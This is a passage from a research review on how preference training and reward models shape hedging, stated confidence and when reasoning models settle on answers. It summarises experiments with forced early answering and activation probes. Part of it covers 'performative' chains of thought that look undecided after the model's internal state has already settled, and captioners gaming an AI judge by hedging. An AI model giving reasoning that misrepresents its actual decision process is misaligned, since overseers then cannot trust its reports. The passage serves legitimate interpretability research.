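Reward models have improved since these studies, but most still penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including Skywork-Llama-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

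Skywork-Llama-8B did badly on the last two. On school maths questions, it scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it only 0.7% of the time, and a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Hedging the right answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models and four question sets.

The older OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it was close to guessing on school maths even without hedges, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Comparing the same wrong answer with and without a hedge avoids this problem. By this measure, the newer Skywork-Llama-8B has the stronger bias against hedges. It scored the hedged version higher in 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 27% to 39% for the OpenAssistant model.

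Fein and colleagues then tried to remove it without retraining. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, h, before calculating its score. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference as a direction p (scaled to length 1), and subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. They used the same method on a different test, in which they added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer. They then measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it could pick out that answer, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

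| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | After correction | Correlation of confidence with correctness | After full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

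The correction almost eliminated the hedging penalty, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, whether or not it could identify the right answer. After the correction, it scored the plain version higher 65% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 34% of the time when it could not. The model's scores evidently contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, but the general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

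Confidence labels were harder to correct. Before correction, the two Llama-based reward models tended to favour higher confidence labels when they could identify the right answer, and removing the whole component eliminated much of this tendency. A half-strength correction (α = 0.5) avoided that loss. Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much the correction would change a language model's wording.

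One reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, did sometimes reward justified doubt. On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong options, it scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one 62.6% of the time. It favoured a plain right answer over a hedged one 84.6% of the time when it could identify the right answer, but only 23.5% of the time when it could not. On school maths, however, it favoured the plain version more than 99% of the time in both situations.

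Some penalty on hedging is reasonable, because a model could otherwise hedge everything to avoid being clearly wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, deliberately includes one. Longer captions are allowed more uncertain phrases, but each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to 61%. This is meant to stop captions from scoring well with the AI judge through systematic hedging, while still allowing occasional doubt. But the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often penalise doubt whether or not it is justified.

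### Wording and settling

The most controlled of these experiments keep the answer fixed and change only the words or number attached to it. They are good evidence of pressure on wording and stated confidence, but they can't show whether there is pressure on *when* a model settles on its answer. Two models might both reply "£100" to the question about the coat, even if one settled on it in the first line and the other tried several calculations first. A rater or reward model that sees only the reply has to score them the same.

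## How a preference for confidence could reach the reasoning

A preference for confident text can act on the reasoning itself if the preference pairs include that reasoning. Some models show their working in the reply, and some developers include the chain of thought in the pairs, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3's reasoning version.

### Reasoning that raters can see

Phrases such as "wait, that can't be right" are useful in reasoning, but they resemble the hedges that raters and most reward models mark down in answers. If self-correction is marked down too, training will make it rarer. The experiments on hedging don't show whether it is, because they mostly tested doubt added to finished answers, which is different from withdrawing a mistake.

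Reward model scores seem to be a poor measure of how useful reasoning is. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models part of a stronger model's chain of thought and checked whether they could finish the problem. They compared each chain's usefulness with its reward model scores on 1,761 problems that all 12 of the stronger models had answered correctly. The correlations were between about −0.09 and 0.02, so among correct answers, these scores hardly reflect how much the reasoning helps another model. A reward model biased against doubt may well penalise useful doubt as well as unhelpful doubt.

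Raters could still have good reason to dislike revision. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 chains of thought that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Chains that reached wrong answers contained more revision, and more late bursts of it, than chains that reached right ones. The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset. A rater who marked down heavy revision would therefore tend to pick right answers. But the model probably revised more because it was stuck, and training it to revise less wouldn't help it solve the problem.

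Much revision also leaves the answer unchanged. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted how often three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer while reasoning. In 84% to 89% of chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed it about five to nine times on average. Training away most of these repeats would save time at little risk. Training away revision is riskier in the other 11% to 16% of chains, where the model proposed more than one answer.

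Confident wording can also help end a model's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues inserted a confident sentence after an answer that the model had gone on to question. This made the model more likely to finish within the next 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the increase was 1.5 to 2.6 times as large as with a neutral sentence. If preference training makes the reasoning sound more confident, it may therefore make the model stop sooner.

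### How far optimization could take it

Even a modest preference can have a large effect once training optimizes for it. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) over the new model's outputs y, and β sets how much it counts. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) to be the same for every output, where r(y) is the output's reward. It follows that:

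π_new(y) = π_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. In place of a reward, it uses β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Solving the formula for r(y) gives this term plus a constant, which cancels out when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

Suppose 40% of a model's chains for some question never revise an answer, and these chains earn 1 point more than the others. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies their weight by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, and their new share is:

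(0.4 × 7.39) / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6) = 2.96 / 3.56 = 83%

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The share of chains that never revise rises only to 52% with β at 2, but exceeds 99.9% with β at 0.1. Rewards for accuracy could also offset the preference. If each revising chain received half a point for being more accurate, the share would rise to 64% instead of 83%. If each received 1.5 points, it would fall to 20%.

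The calculation also assumes that raters can see whether a chain contains a revision. If they see only the reply, two chains that lead to the same reply get the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio of quick to careful chains among those that end in the reply "£100" would then stay the same.

The overall share of chains that never revise can still change if those chains produce confident replies more often. Suppose 80% of the chains that never revise end in a confident reply, compared with 50% of the others, and the extra point now goes to confident replies. With β at 0.5, the share of chains that never revise rises from 40% to 49%. If both kinds of chain produced confident replies equally often, it would stay at 40%. In theory, then, hidden reasoning changes only to the extent that it already correlates with the replies raters like.

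In practice, training adjusts weights that all the chains share, rather than the probability of each chain separately. Rewarding a confident reply could therefore also change reasoning that had no part in producing it.

### Reasoning that raters can't see

Training on replies alone can change hidden reasoning, but the experiments disagree about the direction. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) describes a method in which a model writes its thoughts and then a response. A judge model scores only the response, but the DPO pairs contain both parts. If z stands for the thoughts and y for the response, the quantity that DPO adjusts splits in two:

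β log(π(z, y)/π_ref(z, y)) = β log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) + β log(π(y|z)/π_ref(y|z))

The thoughts therefore get credit for a response that the judge liked, even though the judge never saw them.

Over four rounds of training, the thoughts shrank by 61% with a simple instruction to write a thought process, and by 30% with an instruction to write a draft and evaluate it. Shorter thoughts don't necessarily mean earlier commitment, and the judge used for testing rated the responses higher after training. The method also penalized long responses, which may have shortened the thoughts too. Accuracy on school maths fell, but it also fell in a model trained without thoughts, and only 2.2% of the training prompts involved maths.

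Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found the opposite. They also had a reward model score only the response, but the thoughts grew longer as training went on. Their best model mostly planned its responses from start to finish before this training, but afterwards it often went back to refine earlier parts of the plan. The training prompts were everyday chatbot requests, so refining a plan was not the same as dropping a wrong answer. Still, the result counts against the idea that rewarding polished replies must make models revise less in their hidden reasoning.

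Training can also spread through shared weights. Qwen3 models use the same weights to answer with or without a chain of thought. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models on maths problems with the chain of thought switched off. In the largest, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and the average number of phrases such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The model had started to reason in its ordinary answers. When they reset a small part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes, 75% of the improvement disappeared.

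This is good evidence that training in one mode can draw on behaviour from the other. But the training rewarded correct answers, and the model's habits of reasoning spread into its replies. For the claim about preference training to hold, habits learned from replies would have to spread the other way, into the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues found a possible mechanism by which a preference for confidence could affect reasoning. They asked models to rate their confidence after each proposed answer, then subtracted the average internal activity for low ratings from the average for high ones. Adding this difference back while a model was reasoning made it more confident. It also made the model 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to follow a proposed answer with a word like "wait" or "but". If preference training raises stated confidence through the same internal signal, it could make models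 less likely to revise their answers, even if no one rates the reasoning.

The timing of the boost may matter. When Cheng and colleagues added a weak version from the first word, Olmo 3's reasoning got 15.2% shorter and its accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. When they waited 5,000 tokens before adding it, the reasoning got 7.1% shorter and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This would be expected if early confidence made the model commit prematurely. But the differences are small, and on AIME problems a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the delay than without it.

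The experiment also shows that the signal can control revision, but not that models normally use it that way. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the signal's natural strength correlated moderately with whether the model stopped at an answer (0.49 and 0.64), but in the distilled model the correlation was zero. Cheng and colleagues leave open how training changes the signal. None of these four studies trained a model to give more confident replies and then measured when its hidden reasoning settled on an answer.

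### The first words of an answer

Preference training might encourage early commitment even if raters don't care about confidence, as long as the qualities they do care about appear in an answer's opening words. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting off the ends of the responses in three preference datasets. They trained reward models on what remained and measured how often each picked the better response on RewardBench. They also trained a Llama model with DPO on shortened versions of the Skywork dataset and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to a standard model's, adjusting for length.

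| Part of each response kept | Reward model, Skywork data | Reward model, UltraFeedback data | Reward model, RLHFlow data | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

Dropping the second half of every response did almost no harm, and it helped for the RLHFlow data. But keeping only the first quarter was not enough for DPO, since the Llama model had a win rate of 21.5% before this training.

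Qi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two answers to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Both give a verdict before the reasons, so the first sentence already shows which answer is right. Training on many such pairs would reward a model for getting the verdict right before it has compared any digits, and it could learn to answer first and justify afterwards.

However, the truncation experiment can't show that the signal is concentrated at the start. A good response is usually good throughout, so its first half may be a fair sample of the whole. Training reward models on the second halves alone would help distinguish these explanations. If those models did just as well, the signal would be spread evenly.

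In their other, more informative experiment, Qi and colleagues measured how far a DPO model's predictions differed from those of its SFT version at each position in a response. The gap was largest in the first tokens and then shrank, which suggests that DPO mainly changes how a response begins and that the rest follows from that opening. In a model that reasons before replying, though, the first tokens belong to the chain of thought, which may open with a plan or a restatement of the question instead of an answer.

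### Variety between answers

If preference training concentrates probability on the outputs that score best, repeated answers to one question should become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change in this variety at each training stage, in percentage points, with the base model set at 100%.

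| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Version without a long chain of thought | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training. In the reasoning version, SFT on examples from only two teacher models accounts for nearly all of it. In the other version, DPO accounts for about a third. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO did less in the reasoning version because SFT had left little variety to remove, so the 4 points may understate what DPO would do to a more varied model. Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers, but on maths problems, 57% to 64% of the loss remained among correct outputs alone.

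A model can give less varied answers without committing earlier within each one. Suppose a model works on the coat problem 16 times, and each time it considers £100, finds the mistake and ends with £96. It commits late, even though its answers don't vary. Another model might settle on an answer in its first line every time, choosing £100 in half the runs and £96 in the rest, so its answers vary more even though it commits earlier. Karouzos and colleagues removed the chains of thought before measuring variety, so their figures don't show whether the models committed early or late.

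With its chain of thought switched off, the reasoning version gave answers that were no more varied, but its accuracy fell by 18% on school maths and 32% on harder geometry problems. Part of the fall may have come from using the model in a way it was not trained for. But if the model had usually settled on its answers before it began to reason, accuracy should have fallen much less.

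## When models settle on an answer during reasoning

Switching off a model's chain of thought, as Karouzos and colleagues did, shows whether the model needs its reasoning, but not when it settles on an answer. To find out when, researchers have to interrupt the reasoning or look at the model's internal activity while it reasons.

### Forced early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced forced early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF and split each chain of thought it wrote into sentences. They then made it answer before the first sentence and again after each one, and checked which of these early answers matched its answer after the full chain.

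Suppose a model writes five sentences about the £100 coat. Its forced answers before the first sentence and after each of the five are £100, £100, £96, £100, £96 and £96. It commits after the fourth sentence, where its answer changes for the last time. The £96 after the second sentence doesn't count, because the answer returns to £100 after the third.

The results varied widely between the eight question sets. The last column below is roughly the share of early answers that differed from the final one, averaged over the cuts.

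| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets where answers changed least. These changes did not always improve accuracy. On the logic questions, the model's answer changed often but accuracy rose by only one point, and on HellaSwag the model was more accurate without reasoning.

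An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Lanham and colleagues took it as a sign of post-hoc rationalization, and compared models of different sizes by counting how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects to this measure and adjusts the count for each model and question set. High agreement on ARC Easy, for example, mostly reflects how easy the questions are. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two answers must agree at least 92% of the time, however carefully it reasons.

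### Guesses and settled answers

A model forced to answer will give an answer even if it hasn't settled on one. On the algebra questions, the model was right 28% of the time without reasoning, compared with the 20% expected from picking one of five options at random, so many of those early answers must have been little better than guesses. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase they use to force an answer itself pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

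Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can produce a different answer from the one it would reach if it continued. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested this at 90 points in maths problems where a small reasoning model already had the right answer. At each point, they inserted a sentence saying that the model had made an error and that the correct answer was some other number. When they forced an answer right after this sentence, the model was right only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the planted number. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence.

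The opposite mistake is to treat an answer as settled just because it didn't change again. A model that never settles might have a 5% chance of changing its forced answer at every sentence. In a 50-sentence chain, an average of about 17 sentences, or 35% of the chain, would still follow the last change. A long unchanged stretch at the end is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless the chance of a change has also fallen.

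Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model is to change its preferred move as it reasons in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door, and forced it to choose a move at 98,310 points in its reasoning across 1,276 decisions. The preferred move had a 13.3% chance of changing by the next point in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 1.9% in the last tenth. The model did become more settled, although it changed its preferred move six times on average before settling.

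Another way to check whether a model has settled on an answer is to let it continue several times from the same point in its reasoning and see whether it always reaches the same answer. This only works if the continuations can differ. A model that always picks its most likely next word will reproduce the same ending from every point in its own chain of reasoning, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on commitment time, the repeated ending doesn't show when the model committed.

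### Reading an answer from activations

Researchers can avoid the interruption by using a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, using the activations from a partly finished chain. Probes that used one token at a time did little better than chance. The successful probes combined the activations from all the tokens so far, using weights learned in training.

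A probe can estimate the probability of each option at every point in the reasoning without affecting the model. But a probe trained to predict the final answer can be right before the model has settled on one. If the activations for a question already make one option look likely, the probe can detect this, even though the model might still reach a different answer.

In one chain that Boppana and colleagues describe, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that the model had not committed to. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. As it went through the options, the probe's confidence in the answer for Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning brought up the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer.

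A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues altered a model's activations to shift its calculated preference between "yes" and "no", but this didn't reliably change the answer it wrote. Similarly, Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations gave them little control over the agent's moves, whereas swapping in reasoning text from another decision changed the forced move to match.

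The two methods can also disagree. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, while forced answers did not. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the forcing prompt differs too much from the text these models normally produce. If so, forced answering could make a small model look undecided after it has settled on an answer.

### How much reasoning follows the last change

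Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of much longer chains. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. On average across four kinds of task, its predicted answer changed in only 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

Brief flips were common, at two to three per chain on the multiple-choice and maths questions, so Datta and colleagues also calculated results that ignore any change that doesn't last for several sentences. These are the smoothed results for Qwen3-4B:

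| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 | 43% |
| Maths with numerical answers | 23.5% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 | 57% |

The average of 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. When choosing a tool, the model almost never changed its first choice, and it may not have needed to reason. On the maths questions, where reasoning matters most, it changed its answer in about three-quarters of chains.

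The 760-token figure also calls for caution. It is close to the unweighted average of the four figures in the table, which seem to exclude chains where the answer never changed. If those chains were included, all of their reasoning would count as coming after the last change, and the tool-choice share would be nearly 100%, not 57%. The tool-choice figure must therefore come from roughly a dozen of the 1,000 chains, yet it has a quarter of the weight in the average.

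A model that keeps writing long after its answer last changes hasn't necessarily settled early. Datta and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at medium and high reasoning effort. On the maths questions, it wrote 467 tokens after the last change at medium effort (28% of its reasoning) and 1,438 at high effort (52%). The share of chains in which the answer never changed was almost the same, at 13.3% and 14.6%. Much of the text after the last change depends on how long developers have set the model to reason.

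On three much harder problem sets, including AIME problems from 2026, models changed their answers more often and wrote longer chains of reasoning, but between 32% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change of answer.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues found a larger effect of difficulty in DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. They used MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, and GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions that need several steps of reasoning. Besides probes and forced answers, they used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each chain up to a given point had indicated an answer.

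On MMLU, the probes and forced answers already predicted the final answer well when the reasoning began, but Gemini couldn't predict it from the text until later. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, because the text reads as if the question were still open. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

They summarised the difference by comparing how fast the probe and Gemini improved over a chain. A score near 0 means the two improved at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, so on the hard questions its text revealed the answer about as fast as its internal state did. For gpt-oss, the scores were 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller gap. The evidence for a clean split between easy and hard questions therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1.

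Gemini also marked the steps at which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These chains had about 2 marked steps in every 100, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For backtracking alone, the rates were 0.1 and 0.3 per 100 steps. Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking accompanies real shifts in what the probes detect, and so is not just for show.

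That conclusion holds at most for whole chains. There was no consistent pattern in whether a shift in the probe and a marked step occurred within ten steps of each other. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift on MMLU but not on GPQA, and in gpt-oss the marked steps tended to come before the shift. The chains with more backtracking also include some in which the probe may have been unsure throughout. The results show that a model reconsiders more when it is less certain, but they don't establish that each "wait" marks a change of mind. Even so, the model backtracked more in one group than in the other, which would not be expected if it were only pretending to deliberate.

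### A sudden or gradual change

Scalena and colleagues found that models usually settle on an answer nearer the middle of their reasoning than the end. To see how abruptly this happens, they measured the probability the model gave its leading answer after each sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on competition maths, the largest single rise in this probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and one sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. Chains in which the model first favoured another answer were longer, averaging 688 tokens against 306.

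How early a model settled on an answer depended mostly on which model it was. Google's Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the reasoning after this point mattered by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains for AIME problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. In one version, they cut the chain off at the point of commitment and corrupted the numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and corrupted only the numbers after that point.

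| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer kept, corruption before commitment | Answer kept, corruption after commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. The first version removes any later text that might have corrected the errors, while the second leaves the original working intact for the model to use. Corrupting half of the later numbers still changed 28% of answers. Later reasoning is normally consistent with the answer the model has reached, but it can change that answer when it isn't.

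The sample also limits what we can conclude from the sudden change. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain in which the model was right without reasoning or its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. The remaining chains are, in effect, those that went from wrong to right. They are useful for studying how an answer forms, but they exclude easy questions that a model settles at once and mistakes that it never corrects.

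Okcu and colleagues found a more gradual process in the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning, much as in the maths problems. But the average probability of the move the model eventually chose climbed steadily, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Part of the difference may come from averaging, since many sudden jumps at different places average out to a smooth curve. Averaging can't explain the six changes of preference per decision, though. Choosing a route through a grid may involve more wavering than solving an equation, where one step often produces the answer.

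### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

None of these measurements shows whether settling early did harm. To investigate this, Gai and colleagues looked for flaws in reasoning chains from two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini break each chain into single statements and check each one against the question and the earlier statements.

They then split the chains by the Spearman correlation between confidence and position in the chain. This correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if it shows no trend. They called a chain prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4 and progressively confident otherwise. "Critical" flaws are those likely to affect the final answer.

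| Question set | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, progressive | Critical flaws, premature | Critical flaws, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 4.75 | 3.71 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Prematurely confident chains had more flaws on all four sets, but the difference was large only on the commonsense questions. It was about a tenth on GPQA and MuSR, where premature commitment should do the most harm because the questions need long reasoning.

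The correlation is also an odd measure of *when* a model becomes confident. Suppose confidence is low before the reasoning starts, then jumps to its final level within the first tenth and stays there. The correlation is 0.5, and the chain counts as progressively confident. A chain whose confidence rises from 90% to 100% in equal steps also counts, with a correlation of 1. The "premature" group must therefore be mostly chains in which the model favoured its final answer before it had written anything, while many chains that settled very early will be in the other group. This grouping could have hidden a larger difference, or it could mean that the flaws are associated more with answering from memory than with settling early.

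There is also some reason to doubt the flaw counts. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the chain's reasoning. Gai and colleagues give the example of a question about which ideas a man called James might *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favour the "control model" option, and then chose "manual". They count this as a contradiction, but the question required ruling out options James would like. One doubtful example doesn't overturn the results, and using DeepSeek-R1 as the checker gave the same overall pattern. The two checkers agreed on whether a commonsense chain had any flaw in 83.8% of cases.

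Flaws and wrong answers do not always occur together. On MuSR, 67.2% of the chains that reached the right answer contained at least one flaw, and 18.7% of those that reached a wrong answer contained none.

Pan and colleagues found that in about a third of its mistakes on picture questions, a vision model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning. When they replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one at the end of the reasoning, the correct option's probability fell by 0.074 on average and the wrong option's by only 0.015. So the model still had evidence from the real picture for the correct option, but the written reasoning outweighed it. Shifting the model's attention towards the picture as it answered corrected between 7.2% and 17.8% of its mistakes, depending on the question set, and made between 1.4% and 3.4% of its right answers wrong.

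This is better evidence of harm than a count of flaws, because some of the answers in that count could have been right. But Pan and colleagues measured when the model settled on an answer only in mistaken chains of reasoning, and it may settle just as early when it is right.

### When stopping beats continuing

Zhou and colleagues give a precise way to ask whether more reasoning is worthwhile. At any point in a chain, two probabilities matter: the chance that the answer the model would give now is right, and the chance that the answer it will finish with is right. Then:

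accuracy gained by stopping = P(answer now is right) − P(eventual answer is right)

They call the first probability the model's "commitment", but we use the word differently here because that probability doesn't measure whether the answer will change. If the eventual answer has a 50% chance of being right, stopping at the current answer raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points when that answer has a 75% chance of being right, and lowers it by 25 points when it has a 25% chance. A probe that predicts only whether the chain will end correctly can't distinguish these cases.

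One experiment had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model continue four times from each of 379 points at which it already held the right answer to a maths problem. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model rarely abandoned a right answer, since all four continuations kept it in 348 of the 379 cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Because every starting answer was right, continuing could not raise accuracy, and the experiment does not show how often the model would abandon a wrong answer.

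Zhou and colleagues followed chains that were still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points over this stretch because easy problems finished early and left the hard ones behind, not because longer reasoning made answers worse. When each chain was compared only with itself, the forced answers improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of finished chains lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. In every model they tried, chains that were still running improved on balance.

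They also calculated how much stopping early could improve accuracy at best. A rule with access to the correct answers, stopping each chain at its best point, would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Early commitment therefore can't help much by preventing further reasoning from replacing correct answers with wrong ones, at least in small models on maths problems.

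This comparison can't detect premature commitment by itself. Once a model has committed, its eventual answer is the one it would give now, so the two probabilities are equal and further reasoning doesn't improve the answer. This is true whether the model has solved the problem or has just stopped considering alternatives.

Experiments that cut reasoning short have the same limitation. Datta and colleagues stopped the model when a probe indicated that its answer was final, which saved 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Boppana and colleagues used a similar method to save 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of its accuracy. The discarded reasoning was of little use as written, but it might have been more useful if the model had still been open to another answer. Testing this would mean restarting the model from before it settled, or giving it a good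 reason to reconsider, and comparing the results.

### What the timing leaves unexplained

These studies show that models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, and on easy questions sometimes before they start. They don't show why, because none measured how preference training changes the timing. Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant trained with RLHF but didn't compare its timing with that of the version without RLHF, which they used only to write faulty sentences for another experiment. Gemma 4 settles much earlier than gpt-oss-20b, but the two come from different companies and differ in far more than their preference data.

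Some of the results also fit other explanations. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models mainly to get the final answer right, which does little to reward brevity or revealing the answer early. That could explain why models keep reasoning long after they settle on an answer, without any preference for confidence. Gai and colleagues also found early confidence in base models, before any preference training.

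## Do models revise an answer once they have settled?

Settling early does little harm if a model drops its answer when further reasoning or new information counts against it. Reasoning models often appear ready to do this, because they keep writing phrases such as "let me double-check" after reaching an answer. Researchers can fairly easily count how often these checks change the answer, but it is harder to tell how often the answer should have changed.

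### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of maths problems. They had another model, gpt-oss-120b, mark every line where a chain arrived at a possible final answer. It had to recognise what quantity the question asked for, but it didn't have to solve the problem. People checked 426 of the marked answers and agreed with 94% of them.

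Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a *reflection*, and they sorted reflections into five types:

| Answer before | Answer after | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirms a right answer |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Repeats a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Corrects a mistake |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Replaces one mistake with another |
| Right | Wrong | Abandons a right answer |

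More than 90% of reflections either confirmed a right answer or repeated a mistake. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected one.

These figures understate how readily the models correct wrong answers, because they include checks of answers that were already right. On the easiest of the five problem sets, the best models are right more than 95% of the time, so their checks seldom have anything to correct. Repeated checks also inflate the count of unchanged answers. Suppose a model first says that the coat costs £100, corrects this to £96 and then confirms £96 four times. It has done what it should, but four of its five reflections count as leaving the answer unchanged.

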